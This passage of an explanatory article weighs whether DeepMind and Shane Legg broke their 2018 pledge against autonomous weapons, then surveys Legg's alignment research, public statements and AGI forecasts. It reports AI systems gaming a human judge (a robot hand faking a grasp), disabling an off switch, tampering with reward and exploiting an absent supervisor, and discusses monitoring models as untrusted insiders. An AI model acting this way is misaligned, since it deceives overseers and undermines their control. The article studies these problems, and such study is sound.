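If "support" in the pledge covers knowing help, DeepMind is in a difficult position. It builds one of the world's leading AI models, and Google supplies that model to a customer that wants autonomous drones. Google knew this, because it had entered and left the drone contest weeks before it signed the contract. The reported clause mentions target selection, so both sides had evidently considered that use. DeepMind would have a good answer if the contract ruled out that use, but the reported contract has no binding exclusion.

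There is no evidence that the military has used Gemini for such a weapon. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan in May said that models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. He was more worried about the precedent for later systems. But the pledge also covers development, and engineers could use Gemini to write a weapon's software without putting the model on board. Since the work is secret, outsiders may never find out whether they have done so.

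The duty to adjust safety filters could lead to a clearer breach. If DeepMind's own staff changed Gemini to help a weapon choose people to attack without a human decision, they would be participating in the weapon's development. There is no evidence that the government has asked for this.

Google can say that it sells general-purpose AI and does not build weapons. This is a weak answer to a charge of supporting them, since a company can support a project by supplying something that also has many other uses. The answer gets weaker the more Google adapts the product for the military.

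Google's commitment to human oversight would be a strong defence if Google could enforce it. If a person decides on every strike, the weapons fall outside the pledge, however loose the contract is. But the government decides whether a person has that role, and Google cannot veto its decision. The company can sincerely oppose fully autonomous weapons and still have no way of knowing whether it is helping to make them.

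DeepMind can also point out that the merger with Google Brain made it a different laboratory from the one that signed. Its leadership has changed too, with Hassabis as chairman since August 2026 and Koray Kavukcuoglu running it day to day. The merger helps explain why DeepMind could not stop the deal, but neither change cancels the pledge, and DeepMind could have announced that it could no longer keep it. The agreement as reported is very difficult to reconcile with the pledge, though proving a breach would require evidence of how the military uses the model.

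### Did Legg break his?

The merger does not help Legg, because he made his promise as an individual. His best defence is that he does not set Google's contracts. There is no evidence that he negotiated or approved this one, or adapted Gemini for the Pentagon, and so none that he has participated in making an autonomous weapon.

It is less clear whether Legg supports autonomous weapons by staying at DeepMind. As chief AGI scientist he has more influence over its research than most employees, which counts against him. But we can't tell from his title how much he contributes to Gemini, and somebody who works mainly on AI safety helps the Pentagon less than somebody who improves its targeting. He also never promised to resign over his employer's decisions.

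On the public evidence, Legg has not clearly broken his promise. He could strengthen his case by taking Turner's first option and explaining what he thinks "support" means and which uses of DeepMind's models would make him leave.

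## How do the signatures fit Legg's later work and statements on safety?

Legg later did much of the kind of research the 2015 letter recommended. From 2017 he co-authored a series of papers on getting AI to do what people want, and in 2023 he signed a public warning about extinction from AI. He is not known to have signed either of FLI's calls to halt work on more powerful AI, though in 2026 he said slower releases were worth considering.

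### Learning what people want

The robot vacuum cleaner in the 2015 attachment misbehaves because its reward, the score a learning system is trained to maximize, was badly chosen. Two years later, Legg helped test a way to avoid writing that score by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Legg, Dario Amodei and two others, was a collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI.

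In their method, an agent begins by acting more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is:

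e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Equal totals give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, while a two-point lead gives A about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error to get a high score from the reward model. As the agent's behaviour changes, the person compares new clips, and the reward model learns from those comparisons too.

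Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the agents. With about 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward. With about 5,500 comparisons per game, most of the Atari agents did worse than agents trained on the real score. They did better in the driving game Enduro, because people gave them credit for getting close to overtaking another car. The method also worked for behaviour that is hard to write a formula for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

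The weakness is that the agent learns to please the judge, which is not always the same as doing the task. In one trial, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This is research on what the 2015 attachment calls validity, or whether the designer has asked for the right thing. The method removes the need for a perfect formula but relies on people being able to recognise good behaviour.

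Companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots, including ChatGPT. It made the models more useful as well as better behaved, so the work is hard to count purely as safety research. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg discussed whether DeepMind had sped up safety or capabilities more.

Legg also co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), as did Victoria Krakovna, one of FLI's founders. The paper introduced eight small game worlds, each designed to bring out a particular safety problem. The agent could see its reward but not a second score, which measured whether it behaved as the researchers wanted. In one world the agent earned reward for tomatoes that appeared to be watered, and could step on a square that made every tomato look watered. In another it could disable its own off switch. In a third, a supervisor punished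 it for taking a shortcut but was present only half the time, so an agent that only maximized reward would take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

The researchers tested two leading learning algorithms of the time, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. These worlds cover three of the letter's four technical headings: validity, control and, in a world with a hostile participant, security. They were far simpler than commercial products, but they turned arguments about off switches and cheating into tests for algorithms.

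*Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues, 2018), with Legg as the last author, is a research plan that addresses tasks people cannot easily judge. A person can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but may not be able to tell whether a complicated chip design is any good. Leike and colleagues proposed using reward modeling to train assistants that help with parts of the evaluation. One might estimate the chip's speed and another its heat output. The person would use their reports to judge the design, and those judgments would train the system that produces designs. Repeating the process could extend human judgment to harder and harder tasks, assuming that checking an answer is usually easier than producing it and that the assistants' errors do not accumulate.

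None of this shows that the letter caused the research. Legg was worried about AI years before 2015, and the letter's organisers drew on problems that researchers were already discussing. But unlike many signatories, he did act on the letter's main recommendation.

### The 2025 safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of the approach Legg now supports. Its authors include Legg, Krakovna and Alex Turner, who later resigned over the Pentagon contract. They want to build AGI while avoiding "severe harm", meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. They plan for AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

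Shah and colleagues describe four areas of risk, which can overlap. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm that its developer did not intend, such as attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, such as by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong. Mistakes occur when the system causes harm that it did not foresee, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed repair. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

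The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to handle most mistakes. They leave structural risks aside because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone.

Google DeepMind guards against misuse by testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, the company can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, limit access to vetted users and protect the model from theft. Testers then try to get past these defences. They may get extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they do.

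The first line of defence against misalignment is to train the model well, using AI to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, which is close to what Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by treating the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. Shah and colleagues warn that using the monitor's findings to train the model might teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The robot hand and the absent supervisor are examples of the same problem at a much smaller scale.

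The work on misuse corresponds roughly to security in the 2015 attachment, and the work on misalignment to validity and control. Verification has a smaller role. Shah and colleagues say that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They want a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that a system is safe, rather than a mathematical proof. This fits the doubts Legg expressed in 2011 about early safety proofs. The plan mostly doesn't cover the letter's questions about jobs and law.

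Much of the 2018 pledge also falls outside the safety plan by Shah and colleagues. The plan's definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intended. If a developer agreed to let an army use its model in an autonomous weapon, and the model worked as intended, the result would be neither. Legg's safety research is therefore little help in judging whether he kept his promise about weapons, because an AI system could pass every test in the plan and still be one that the pledge forbids him to support.

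### Which public statements he signed

Legg also signed a broader warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit separate from FLI. The statement is a single sentence saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories include Hassabis, Manyika and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

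The table sets this statement beside the 2015 letter, the 2018 pledge and three other documents that FLI organised.

| Statement | What it asks | Did Legg sign? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter (January 2015) | More research to make AI robust and beneficial | Yes |
| Asilomar AI Principles (January 2017) | Support for 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risk, including avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | No confirmed signature |
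| 2018 pledge (July 2018) | No participation in or support for lethal autonomous weapons, and laws against them | Yes |
| Pause Giant AI Experiments (March 2023) | A pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4, imposed by governments if necessary | No confirmed signature |
| Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Yes |
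| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support | No confirmed signature |

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement goes further than the 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction. Opinion had also moved among people who signed both. Bart Selman, who had said in 2015 that superintelligence was not much of a worry, signed the 2023 statement, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had complained about fear-mongering. Legg's view had changed less, since he was already calling AI his top risk for the century in 2011. Several people signed the statement while racing to build AGI, which they could do because it gives no probability of extinction and proposes no policy.

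Legg might be best described as willing to endorse research, warnings and some prohibitions, but not to publicly back a halt to DeepMind's main work. By signing the 2018 pledge, he joined a call for governments to pass laws against a whole class of weapons, so he is not against prohibitions in general. DeepMind gave up little in 2018 by refusing to build autonomous weapons, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 would have stopped it from training its most advanced models.

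Even that rests partly on missing signatures, which are weak evidence. A laboratory founder who privately wanted a pause might not sign a call for one because people would take his signature as a promise on the company's behalf. He might support a pause only if competitors joined, think six months was the wrong length, or have ignored the email. The Asilomar Principles show the danger of reading too much into a missing name, since Legg spoke at the conference that produced them and signing would have committed him to little.

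Legg's research gives a clearer indication of his views. In a paper he co-wrote, Shah and colleagues describe their plan as an approach to building AGI, so they assume the work will continue. They also think companies need to agree on safety standards to prevent a race to the bottom. That might justify delay in some circumstances, but they do not call for a general halt.

### The DeepMind Institute and the call for slower releases

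On 16 September 2026, Legg, Manyika and Hassabis launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays about AGI by researchers inside and outside Google. Legg is its managing editor. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the three directors wrote in their introductory essay that today's AI still fails at some basic tasks but that they expected "those gaps to be closed soon". They named cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with the possible loss of control over future systems that improve themselves.

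The DeepMind Institute's directors said they created it because society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on AGI (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). This takes up the 2015 letter's call to involve economists and philosophers. One of the first essays evaluates eleven policies for handling economic disruption, and another is about what kind of society people should want. None of the launch essays is mainly about military AI. The institute also says its essays are not Google's official view, so authors have some freedom, but their recommendations don't bind the company.

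Shah and Anca Dragan, another author of the 2025 plan, wrote the institute's first essay on safety. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this text for signs of deception. Shah and Dragan criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for what they considered a worrying decline in the readability of its reasoning, according to 凤凰网. They thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable, and that regulation could help. They also thought companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to stay transparent. The criticism may be right, but it is also convenient for Google, which competes with OpenAI.

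Legg went a little further in an interview with the Financial Times. He said AI was advancing very fast and that its capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Amodei, his co-author from 2017, had just called on the industry to slow the release of its most advanced models without stopping research. Constantin quotes Legg as calling this proposal "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". Legg also said that people still needed to discuss how it would work.

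This is the closest Legg has come to supporting a slowdown, but he did not commit himself or DeepMind to one. Slower releases would also be a much weaker measure than a pause. They would give companies more time to test models before the public could misuse them, but a company could still use its newest model internally. If the main danger is AI that speeds up the development of better AI, much of that danger could arise before any release.

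### Legg's timelines

Legg measures progress towards "minimal AGI". In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a podcast that Google DeepMind released in December 2025, he described a scale running from minimal to full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, according to Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, an online summary of the episode. It does not have to match the best human scientists or artists, but it cannot be brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at something most people find easy. Legg can therefore be impressed by current models and still say they fall short.

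For many years Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, a figure he gave in 2011 and repeated for minimal AGI in September 2026. That September he also rejected claims by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had already arrived. In late November he raised his estimate to about 65% for minimal AGI before 2028. The change may be larger than 15 percentage points, because "by 2028" could have included the whole of that year, while "before 2028" excludes it.

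He also thinks that progress might not stop there. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider how AI might go on to become artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that surpasses large organisations of people. Legg is the last author, and his former supervisor Marcus Hutter is another. They estimate that each year computing hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times more efficient. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or a thousandfold increase over three years.

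More compute does not guarantee a matching increase in ability. Genewein and colleagues say that progress may reach its limits by the end of the decade, or that AGI may take longer than a few years. They also think AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress until a bottleneck slows it. They do not know when that would happen, and recommend measuring how much of AI research has been automated.

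### Can research still come first?

The 2015 letter's approach depends on early research producing usable results before they are needed, which is harder to rely on when timelines are shorter. Reward learning did produce them in time, but ChatGPT came about five years after Legg's 2017 paper. The start of 2028 was only thirteen months away at the end of November 2026. If Legg's forecast is right, a new idea would have to move from paper to product much faster to help with minimal AGI.

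Josh Engels, who had recently left DeepMind's AGI safety team, also warned in September that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

Legg has not answered this difficulty directly, but the 2025 plan comes close to answering it. Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favoured "anytime" safety measures, which a company could quickly add to the way it already trains and runs its models. If AI began to speed up its own development, people would have little time to notice and fix problems, and AI might need to do more of the safety work itself. They also assumed that abilities would grow fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increased, even if the calendar time between steps became very short. Researchers could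 then test their methods on each generation of models before the next arrived.

This is a sensible way to prepare for an uncertain deadline, and better than waiting for a proof that may never come. But it depends on companies using the time between generations for testing, which competition discourages. It also depends on AI helpers trustworthy enough to check other AI, since a misaligned helper could make the checks worthless. Shah and colleagues leave new risks from superintelligence for later work. That would be easier to justify if the gap between AGI and superintelligence were long, but Legg's 2026 paper with Genewein gives reasons to think it could be short.

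Legg's September remark fits his forecast better than the 2015 letter does, because slower releases could give researchers some of the time they need. If he thinks minimal AGI is more likely than not before 2028, the details he left for discussion are urgent: how long a company should wait before releasing a model, what tests the model should pass first, and whether the same limits should apply to models the company uses only internally.
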